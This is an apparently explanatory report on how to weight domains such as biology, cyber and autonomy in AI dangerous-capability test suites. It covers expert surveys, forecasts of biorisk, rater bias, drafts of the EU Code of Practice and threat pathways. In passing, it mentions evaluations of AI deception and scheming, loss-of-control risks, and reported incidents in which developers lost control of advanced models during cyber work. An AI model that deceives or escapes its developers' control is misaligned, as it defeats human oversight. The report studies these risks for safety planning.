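The simplest method is to have experts rate the importance of each domain from 1 to 5. Each rating takes a few seconds, but the expert considers each domain alone and can give all of them a 5. If an expert rates biology 5 and both cyber and autonomy 4, dividing each rating by the total gives weights of 38%, 31% and 31%. These weights imply that biology matters 1.25 times as much as cyber, which the expert never claimed.

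Experts who must divide 100 points among the domains have to make trade-offs, because a point given to biology can't go to cyber. Their answers still depend on how the domains are listed. Splitting cyber into two domains, for example, would tend to raise its total. Real lists can also be lopsided. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind one American list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards those threats.

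Pairwise comparison breaks the problem into smaller questions. In the best-known version, Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, the expert compares two domains at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose an expert considers biology 3 times as important as cyber and 5 times as important as autonomy, and cyber twice as important as autonomy. The analyst multiplies each domain's ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself, and takes the cube root:

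biology: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.47

cyber: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.87

autonomy: (1/5 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.46

Dividing each by the total gives weights of 65%, 23% and 12%. The method also exposes contradictions. Since 3 × 2 = 6, a perfectly consistent expert would have called biology 6 times as important as autonomy, but the expert's answer of 5 is close enough. If the expert had called autonomy more important than biology, the analyst would need to ask again.

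In all three methods, experts judge importance in the abstract, but a weight in a combined score sets how many points in one domain offset a point in another. An expert can call biology extremely important and have no view on that number. If models barely differ in biology, the same expert may reasonably care more about a 40-point gap in cyber.

In swing weighting, experts directly judge how much the gap between the bottom and top of each domain's range matters. Each expert imagines a model at the bottom of the range in every domain and picks the domain where a rise to the top would be most alarming. That rise gets 100 points, and the expert scores the rises in other domains in proportion to it. The figures here are invented.

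| Domain | Swing in score | Expert's points | Weight if each range is rescaled to 0–1 | Weight if scores stay as they are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 to 90 | 100 | 50% | 36% |
| Cyber | 40 to 60 | 25 | 12.5% | 32% |
| Autonomy | 10 to 70 | 75 | 37.5% | 32% |

Both sets of weights reflect the same judgement. Cyber's weight is only 12.5% because its swing covers just 20 points, and the expert considers a one-point rise in cyber as alarming as a one-point rise in autonomy. Swing weighting is the best of the four methods for a weighted mean, but it is also the most demanding, because the expert has to know what a rise from 40 to 60 on a particular set of cyber tasks would mean for the world.

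### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI governance and risk.

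The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and ranged from toxic content to weapons. Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm during the next five years. This differs from the 100-point method, which divides points among risks to weight them against each other. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and democracy. The levels for deaths and money were as follows.

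| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

If companies and governments carry on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. No risk fell below 5%. The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable and held general-purpose model developers and government bodies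 most responsible.

The next table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity. The last two columns show the results as weights, with each figure divided by the total for the five risks.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Weight from severity | Weight from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 20.1% | 23.4% |
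| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 19.8% | 14.2% |

Weights based on severity are nearly equal, while those based on the chance of catastrophe range from 14% to 24%. The severity weights are so similar partly because averaging the levels hides the worst cases. Suppose one expert is certain that a risk will cause substantial harm, and another sees an even chance of negligible and catastrophic harm. Both ratings average 3, yet the first expert expects at most 99 casualties and the second sees a 50% chance of more than a million deaths. As with the five-point scales in job analysis, the numerical steps between levels are far too small for the differences in harm they represent.

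The chance of catastrophe is therefore the better basis for weights, but the estimates are imprecise. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap, even though the two rank first and last. The weights also depend on whether they assume new countermeasures. Without them, competitive dynamics and power centralization have similar chances of catastrophe. Countermeasures cut the chance to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 11% for power centralization. A planner could therefore give more weight to competitive dynamics because countermeasures reduce that risk more, or to power centralization because more risk remains.

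Even precise figures would not help much in weighting a dangerous-capability suite, because the two relevant ratings cannot be split into separate weights for biology, cyber and autonomy. "Dangerous capabilities" is a single item that covers weapons development, cyber offence, persuasion, deception, AI development and self-replication. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware as well as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Saeri and colleagues explain that "Weapons and cyberattacks" is about people deliberately using AI as a tool, while "Dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and systems that pursue their own aims. They accept that an AI that helps make a bioweapon could belong in both. The other three risks in the table are not capabilities.

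The severity scale makes the comparison even harder. If its death and dollar thresholds for catastrophe are equally bad, one death corresponds to $100,000. The thresholds in xAI's framework imply about $10 million per death, and those in OpenAI's imply about $100 million. Compared with either company's definition, the scale makes it far easier for an expensive cyberattack to reach the top level relative to a deadly epidemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

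They also warn that their experts are not trained forecasters and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine experts worked at frontier AI companies. Many of the panellists are among the paper's 188 authors. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. These limitations matter less for the study's main finding for governments, that experts see serious danger from many sources, than for domain weights, which would depend on small differences between risks.

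### Ratings of research on evaluations

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. It lists tests for separate domains. The survey team invited 515 people between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 rated at least one area.

On a five-point scale, respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses). The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The table shows three areas that match domains in a dangerous-capability suite.

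| Evaluations of | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 34% |
| Deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 34% |
| Cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 32% |

These weights are also nearly equal, and each is based on ratings from only three or four people. If one of the three people who rated weapons evaluations had scored them one point lower, their importance rating would have fallen to 4.33, moving them from second place to last. O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional and advise against treating them as ground truth.

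The wording would obscure differences between domains even with a thousand raters. Someone who thinks better biology tests would prevent ten times as much harm as better cyber tests can strongly agree that both would reduce risk "significantly". The statement is also about research on tests, so a person might consider biology the gravest danger and still rate biology evaluations low, because they think the existing ones are good enough or that no test would stop a determined attacker.

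O'Brien and colleagues dropped any area with two or fewer ratings on either question. This removed 29 of the 105 areas, including evaluations of automated AI research and every area under privacy, fairness and ethics. A funder who based a budget on the published scores would give these areas nothing because too few respondents chose to rate them.

Asking about tractability separately was useful because important work is not always tractable. Respondents rated access control (restricting who can reach a model and how) 4.75 for importance, the same as evaluations of deception, but only 2.75 for tractability. Irregular, an AI security company, found a similar split in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*. Its most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while its most important ones tend to need large-scale action by institutions or governments.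 A team that divided its time by importance alone would spend much of it on work it could not finish.

### Asking what a test result would change

The Forecasting Research Institute took an approach closer to swing weighting. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI reached a particular result on a test.

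The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. This figure connects a test result to an amount of harm, which an importance rating does not do.

The study also found that the increase in risk depends heavily on defences. According to a memo by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With stronger protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. The increase over the baseline fell from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1, so a biology weight based on these answers would be about 90% lower with both defences in place.

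*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly converts capability results into a dollar estimate of harm. It considers an AI system that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also does well in a study of attack planning. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. These figures imply an average of 2 million deaths per epidemic, valued at $12 million each. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

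Comparable answers for cyber would produce weights. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a cyber panel thought a certain test result would raise the annual chance of a $100 billion attack from 2% to 5%. The expected loss would rise by $3 billion a year, against $120 billion for biology, so biology would get about 98% of the weight. At the $100,000 per death implied by the Delphi scale, however, the biology figure would be only $1 billion, and cyber would get 75%. Experts on viruses or networks have no special authority over the value of a death, so a team should set that value openly and ask the experts only for the probabilities. (Google DeepMind has used expert cost estimates in its work on cyberattacks, but those alone do not settle the exchange rate with biology.)

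The answers depend on the accuracy of the experts' predictions, some of which can now be checked. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A second survey found an error in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models. The figures below are the percentages of novices who completed all three core tasks.

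| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction: 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction: 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction: all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. Scaling every estimate by the same factor would correct one error and worsen the other.

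After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double their original estimate. The earlier panel had multiplied its estimate by five in response to a good score on a written test, although one would expect a laboratory result to count for more.

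The new panel's estimates started at 0.3%, although o3 had already met the condition for the earlier panel's 1.5% estimate. The new panel's figure was lower even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, since it also counted $1 trillion in damage. The panels had different members and the second contained more superforecasters, so the experts did not necessarily contradict themselves. Still, a team should be wary of setting a weight from what experts say a result would mean to them before it happens, and it would be better to ask them again afterwards.

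### When raters use the scale differently

Raters can broadly agree on a ranking and still give very different scores. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how three specialists and a language model scored AI responses on two 100-point scales. The specialists agreed closely with one another (correlations of 0.91 and 0.85). The language model ranked the responses in a broadly similar order to the specialists but scored them 23.8 points higher on one scale and 18.4 points higher on the other.

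Psychologists call such a consistent difference rater severity, and it affects weights in two ways. First, it changes how evenly the weights are spread across domains. An expert who scores three domains 60, 40 and 20 gives them weights of 50%, 33% and 17%. An expert who scores each domain 20 points higher gives them weights of 44%, 33% and 22%, even though the gaps between the scores are the same.

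Differences in raters' strictness can reverse the order of domains when different people rate different domains. Suppose a strict rater gives biology 70 and a generous one gives cyber 80. If they also rated fraud, at 40 and 60 respectively, the generous rater seems to score about 20 points higher, so the strict rater would give cyber about 60, below biology's 70. Without a domain that both had rated, nobody could estimate this difference.

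The Delphi study is vulnerable to this problem because a different group rated each risk. The five highest severities lie within 0.05 of a point, so a slight difference in how two groups used the scale could change their order. All the experts also picked the three risks that most concerned them from the full list of 24, which offers a check. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while overreliance on AI came eighth but ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how readily people think of risks outside their own field, or concerns that the severity scale missed.

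Ratings by specialists may also be inflated, because people who choose to study a danger tend to think it serious. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting researchers who had published on each area, and because the answers were anonymous, they could not check whether people favoured their own work. Restricting ratings to specialists excludes uninformed guesses, but the virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, made the least accurate predictions about the trial. This is weak evidence about virologists in general, since there were only 17 of them and the difference from the other respondents was not statistically significant. Having virologists rate biology and professional forecasters rate cyber would still be risky, because the virologists' median prediction for novices with AI was 2.5 times that of the superforecasters, and a difference that large would obscure most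 real differences between domains.

Raters may also let one overall impression colour every score, which is known as a halo effect. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe a bank panel that watched demonstrations of ten AI products and scored each on nine qualities, such as memory, planning and tool use. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of scores move together, was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel measured about one and a half qualities instead of nine.

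Good products may be good at many things, and the bank did not keep each rater's scores, so nobody could check individual raters for a halo effect. But the case shows how such an effect can hide a weighting problem. When Ali and colleagues doubled the weight of some qualities and halved that of others, the products stayed in the same three tiers. Scores that all reflect one impression will give similar results under almost any weights, so this stability does not show that the weights were sound. General anxiety about AI could have a similar effect on risk ratings. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether people who rated one risk as severe tended to rate the others as severe too.

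### What disagreement means

Experts may disagree because they expect different things to happen, value outcomes differently, or understood the question differently. More evidence can settle disagreements about what will happen, and clearer wording can settle misunderstandings of the question. Differences in values will remain, and averaging hides them. If half a panel would give biology 60% of the weight and the other half would give it 20%, the average is 40%, a weight that no one on the panel supports.

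The three rounds of a Delphi study help most with misunderstandings. In this study, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and other people's reasons. Their own earlier answers were filled in when they returned, which saved time but may have discouraged them from changing their minds. Saeri and colleagues report that, on severity, the experts disagreed most sharply about how much probability to give catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as dangerous capabilities.

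The middle half of the estimates in the first survey by Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When estimates differ this much, the choice between mean and median can matter more than the choice of experts. If five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the 10% answer. The Delphi study reports means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. This may explain part of the gap between the Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks over five years, which is about 4.6% a year, and the institute's 0.3% a year for epidemics. The Delphi item also covers many more kinds of attack and has a much lower financial threshold, so the two figures should not be compared directly as weights.

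Agreement needs care as well, because people in a Delphi study may move towards the group without learning anything.

Expert answers also go out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners on military, cyber, intelligence and weapons risks. The survey closed before several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models during cyber work, and a comment in the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* acknowledges that these would have influenced the results. Some of that change would reflect real learning about what models can do, but some would come from vivid recent news, which could raise cyber's weight and lower biology's even though nothing about biology had changed.

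### Making expert judgement more useful

One remedy is to give more influence to people whose predictions have proved accurate. Parry and colleagues scored their respondents on 12 questions with known answers and selected the top 15 (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts). This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the trial results and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for the full group. A team that applied this correction to biology but had no equivalent test for its cyber experts would nearly halve biology's weight for no good reason. Accuracy about an eight-week laboratory trial is also limited evidence of accuracy about rare catastrophes.

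Reporting the spread of the experts' answers takes almost no extra work. In the earlier two-model example, Model A ranks above Model B once biology's weight exceeds 0.40. If a panel's average is 0.45 but the middle half of its answers runs from 0.30 to 0.60, the panel has not settled which model is more dangerous. A team that publishes only the average hides that disagreement. If the middle half ran from 0.45 to 0.60, the remaining disagreement would hardly affect the ranking, and the team could stop surveying the experts.

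To assess how governments could respond to AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues propose that experts explain in words why a measure would or would not work, and that a separate scorer turn every explanation into a rating on the same scale. Differences between the ratings would then reflect the experts' reasoning rather than how they use a rating scale. Several experts would also assess some of the same cases so that their agreement could be measured. Their pilot was only a rough version of this, because the research team supplied the ratings itself, for 13 of 65 measures, and rated each at most twice.

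Using a single scorer removes differences between raters, but that scorer's bias affects every score. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a language model could do the scoring. The FUSE results indicate that this would produce a usable ranking but unreliable absolute values. The scores would be acceptable for ranking domains, but converting them into percentages or comparing them with a fixed threshold would be risky unless human experts scored a sample and the team corrected the model's scores for any difference.

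They also prefer simple yes-or-no conditions to a combined score, because a small panel can answer those more reliably than it can place things on a fine scale. Developers that use threshold rules could likewise ask experts for thresholds instead of weights. For each test, they would ask experts at what result they would want safeguards in place, so no expert would have to compare harms from different domains, such as a virus and a power cut. If five biologists answer 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 80%, a threshold of 50% would come too late for one of them and soon enough for the other four.

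## What stakeholders and the public contribute

Specialists have evidence on how likely and how severe a harm is, but weighing one harm against another is a value judgement, and the people who would suffer the harms have at least as good a claim to make it as specialists do. For example, biologists can estimate how many more novices would grow a virus successfully with a model's help, but their training does not equip them to judge how bad that is compared with a week without electricity in a large city.

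### The factual and value parts of a weight

A domain's importance is the sum, over every kind of harm it could cause, of

expected amount of the harm × value of avoiding one unit of it.

Specialists estimate the amounts of harm, such as deaths or dollars lost per year, but somebody also has to set the values placed on those harms. These include the value of a death, which greatly changed biology's weight in the comparison with cyber. Suppose one fraud costs a million people $100 each and another costs 1,000 people $100,000 each. Both losses total $100 million, but an economist's measurements cannot settle whether they are equally bad, or how much weight to give harm to children, foreigners or future generations.

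The two parts are not fully separate. Someone has to decide which harms to count before a specialist can estimate them, and affected people sometimes know facts that specialists don't. A hospital manager, for example, may know better than a security researcher how long the wards can work without a network.

One argument for consulting affected people is that the weights will reflect somebody's values anyway. For example, the definitions of severe harm in xAI's and OpenAI's frameworks imply values for a human life that differ about tenfold. People may also be more willing to accept a costly safeguard or a delayed product if they helped decide what it was worth.

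However, few people have ever had to compare an epidemic with a power cut, so their survey answers may depend on the wording or on recent news. A majority may also care little about a harm that falls on a small group. Elected legislators already make such trade-offs and, unlike survey respondents, can be voted out.

These are good reasons to limit the public's influence, but they don't justify leaving value judgments to specialists, because specialists' answers also shift with wording and news. A reasonable division would have specialists estimate the probabilities and let affected people influence the value judgments, with legal limits on how far a majority can discount a minority's rights.

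### Why worry is not a weight

A public survey fits this division only if it asks about values alone. Asking people which AI risk worries them most also brings in their beliefs about likelihood. Suppose a respondent scores the harm of a biological attack at 100 and that of a cyberattack at 10, and thinks their chances are 1% and 20%. The expected harm is 1 for the biological attack and 2 for the cyberattack, so the respondent worries more about the cyberattack despite rating the biological attack ten times as harmful.

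An analyst might mistake those worries for values and multiply them by experts' probabilities, which would count the probabilities twice. If the experts also say 1% for biology and 20% for cyber, biology gets 0.01 and cyber gets 0.4, so cyber has 98% of the weight. The respondent's own beliefs would give it 67%.

A better survey would describe two events as equally likely and ask which one the government should prevent. The choice might be between an epidemic that kills 10,000 people and a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity for a week. The interviewer then lowers the number of deaths until the respondent switches. Someone who switches at 2,000 considers the power cut about as bad as 2,000 deaths, and an analyst can combine that figure with experts' probability estimates. This method takes longer than asking people how worried they are, and some people will refuse to answer.

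Comparing the public's ranking of risks with the experts' also requires asking both groups matching questions. The Delphi panel rated "Weapons and cyberattacks" as a single item with a five-year horizon. If a public survey listed biological weapons and hacking separately, or used the respondent's lifetime as the time frame, a different ranking would not show that the public and the panel disagreed.

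### How the European list changed between drafts

Outsiders commented on the list of domains in the EU's Code of Practice. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code. The EU's AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests at stake. According to the European Commission, the participants included model developers, companies that build on their models, industry organisations, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics. They could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks.

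The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) and 336 to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). These totals overstate how many people commented on the risks. The feedback form (COMMUNIA, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey*, 2024) let respondents choose which sections to answer, and some may have cared only about copyright.

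The table follows the main risks through the three drafts. "Required" means that every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required |
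| Automated AI research | Required | Merged into loss of human oversight | Not a separate required risk |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Optional |
| Privacy | Suggested example | On a list to consider | Optional |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question to respondents | On a list to consider | Optional |

Readers can trace some changes to comments. In the second draft, the chairs dropped a rule that a company's safety report must match the one it used internally, explaining that respondents had called it onerous and feared it would distort internal decisions. They did not cite respondents' views to explain the merger of automated AI research. Their note on the risk list describes the criteria they used, such as how fast a harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. None of the three opening statements reports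 how many respondents supported a change to the list.

Other comments had no visible effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned that the wording on discrimination could lead companies to neglect smaller minorities, and that "illegal" was too narrow (CDT, 2024). The second draft still said "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Suppose a biased hiring model harms 1% of a group of 40 million people and half of a group of 40,000. It harms 400,000 people in the large group and 20,000 in the small one, so a test based on scale gives priority to the large group, although each member of the small group is 50 times as likely to be harmed. Whether to prioritise the number of people harmed or each person's risk is a value judgement.

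The third draft then made discrimination an optional risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the chairs' reason, which was that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT replies that most of the Act's duties on fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems and not to the models inside them. The Digital Services Act, one of those other laws, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

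CDT also criticises the drafters for reading the Act to mean that a systemic risk must come from a model's most advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. More experiments could help settle this part of the dispute, which is factual. The rest concerns the law and who is responsible for what. The chairs did not argue that discrimination matters less than cyberattacks, so it would be a mistake to read the list as a ranking of their values.

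The move still had large practical effects. Under the third draft, companies had to define an unacceptable level only for the risks they selected, and CDT points out that outside assessors had to check only the risks a company had identified. An optional risk could therefore get zero weight even if no one had judged it unimportant.

Industry also objected. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* argues that the four required risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers, and that only cyber offence is reasonably concrete. Hugging Face hosts other people's open models, so it has an interest in light duties for small developers, but it may still be right about the burden. The final Code kept the four risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the other risks that companies must look for under the Code include those to fundamental rights.

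### A benchmark with weights from its users

Companies that buy AI products have helped set weights more directly. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with seven companies to build the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval*, which cover six occupational domains, including finance and procurement. They spent about a month with each company, meeting at least weekly to agree on the tasks and how to mark them.

Experts set the weights within each task. If they gave a report's figures a weight of 0.7 and its written analysis 0.3, a report with perfect figures and half marks for analysis would score 0.85. Lu and colleagues then average the task scores in each domain and give all six domains equal weight. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement has 23, so one task in human resources affects the total about twice as much as one in procurement.

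Lu and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to pay people for the same work, which gives a second set of domain weights. The table compares two of the 14 combinations of model and software they tested. The middle row gives every task equal weight and can be calculated from their domain scores.

| Weighting | Claude Opus 4.6 in Codex | Gemini 3 Pro in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Equal domains | 53.5 | 50.8 |
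| Equal tasks | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Cost of human labour | $86,000–$129,000 | $89,000–$133,000 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads on both averages, but Gemini 3 Pro did more valuable work because it was better at finance and software. The difference in value is only about 3%, and Lu and colleagues repeated the full test only for their best combination, so the reversal may not be reliable. They recommend that each organisation buying a system weight the domains by its own mix of work, and this advice does not depend on the reversal.

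That advice doesn't apply to dangerous capabilities. A bank and a hospital can choose different AI products, but they share the risk of an epidemic. A company that buys a bad product also bears much of the loss, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model may bear very little of the harm it causes.

Even in AlphaEval, some affected people had no say. In one task, an agent picks six of 24 applicants for an internship, and its score depends on how well its choices match the employer's actual interview decisions. An agent that matches those decisions scores well even if they were unfair to some applicants.

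The method for weighting within tasks would transfer better, since virologists could judge how much each step of a laboratory protocol should count. Their marking scheme would need regular review, because several of the partner companies raised their standards during the project as agents improved.

### Secrets, lobbying and people who are not in the room

Governments may have secret information about groups trying to obtain pathogens. Separating facts from values helps here, because people do not need this information to judge how bad an epidemic would be. Officials with clearance could supply the probabilities and combine them with values that the public set openly.

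The published weights could still reveal how likely officials think each event is. If everyone knows that the public considers an epidemic six times as bad as a power cut, and the final weights are three to one, anyone can work out that officials think the epidemic is half as likely as the power cut. Publishing rounded weights or ranges would reveal less, but would make the officials' work harder to check.

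Organised groups can distort an open consultation by sending more replies. Suppose 276 people give biology 40% of the weight and a campaign sends 60 identical replies giving it 10%. The average falls to about 35%, while the median stays at 40%. Using the median protects against a small campaign, but not against one that supplies more than half the replies.

Giving each type of participant one vote would prevent this, but the result would depend on how the organisers define the types. The Commission's list names model developers, downstream companies and industry organisations separately but civil society only once, so business would outvote civil society by at least three to one.

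Developers also had the advantage of workshops that the chairs of the Code held specifically for them. This makes sense because developers know which tests are feasible, but they also benefit from shorter lists. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign. The letter offers no direct evidence of this pressure, and the chairs gave different reasons for the changes.

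The signatories make a stronger case when they describe a less visible way for companies to influence the list. One argument for the third draft was that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories object that only one of the industry frameworks the chairs cited seriously addresses human rights and child sexual abuse material. The second draft's criteria also favoured risks that some developers or researchers had already shown how to assess. A company can therefore influence a public list without lobbying, through what it chose to test years earlier.

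Funding can also create a conflict of interest. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built and OpenAI then used to promote its o3 model. The two organisations kept the arrangement secret until o3's release, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. That case concerns trust in a score rather than domain weights, but a developer that paid for a dangerous-capability test would have a similar interest in its contents. Disclosing the funding before the test begins would be a simple precaution.

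Some people are missing from all of these processes. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had built most of the popular datasets. Branford and Kraft argue that many individually defensible choices can add up to such exclusion without any bad intentions. Their evidence comes from general benchmarks, but the same could easily happen with a danger suite. An epidemic would cross borders, but the people who comment on a European or American list mostly live in Europe or America. Paying a random sample of people from several countries to take part would reach more of those at risk than an open call for comments, which favours organisations with staff to answer it.

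### Publishing several weightings

If stakeholders cannot agree on the values, testers could publish the combined score under several sets of weights. For example, hypothetical stakeholders might disagree about how to weight the scores of the earlier Model A, with 90 in biology, 10 in cyber and 20 in autonomy, and Model B, with 45 in each.

| Weighting | Biology / cyber / autonomy | Model A | Model B |
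|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 60% / 20% / 20% | 60 | 45 |
| Equal weights | 33% / 33% / 33% | 40 | 45 |
| Bank regulator | 20% / 60% / 20% | 28 | 45 |

The models' order depends on values, and a single average of the stakeholders' weights would hide that. If Model A came first in every row, the stakeholders could stop arguing about weights and focus on whether the tests were any good.

Developers could advertise their model's score under whichever weighting makes it look safest. Testers can limit this by fixing the weightings before they see any results and always publishing the domain scores beside the weighted scores. They also need to keep the number of weightings small, because any developer could find a favorable one among thirty.

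Reweighting can't add a domain that the suite leaves out. A civil-rights group given this table could divide its 100 points among biology, cyber and autonomy but could not assign any to discrimination. CDT made this kind of complaint about the European list. Stakeholders therefore need a say in which domains testers include as well as in how much each one counts.

Publishing several thresholds would be more useful for release decisions than publishing several averages. Suppose the health agency wants safeguards once a model scores 60 in biology, the bank regulator at 80 and the developer at 85. Model A scored 90, so all three would want safeguards. Only the health agency would want them for a model that scored 75, so someone would have to choose which threshold to apply. Using the lowest gives the most cautious group a veto, and using the highest gives one to the least cautious. A regulator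 who answers to elected politicians is better placed to make that choice than the developer, which profits from an early release.

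## What attack records and threat pathways show

Experts and the public can help judge how bad a harm would be, but testers still have to work out which abilities would cause it. Just as a licensing board starts from what people do at work, testers can start from the threat pathway for a harmful act and put most of their effort into the bottlenecks that a model might remove.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tasks for AI agents, recommends matching each task to one step of a pathway, so that the results together indicate how far along the pathway a model could get. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording in which a developer describes the attacker it is worried about, a barrier that would stop many such attackers, and the test that addresses that barrier. Readers can then challenge the developer's choice of barrier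 if they think the real one is elsewhere.

### Why the hardest step counts most

Suppose a thief wants to steal a painting from a museum, and every step has to succeed. The table gives the chance of success at each step for the thief alone and with help from two imaginary models.

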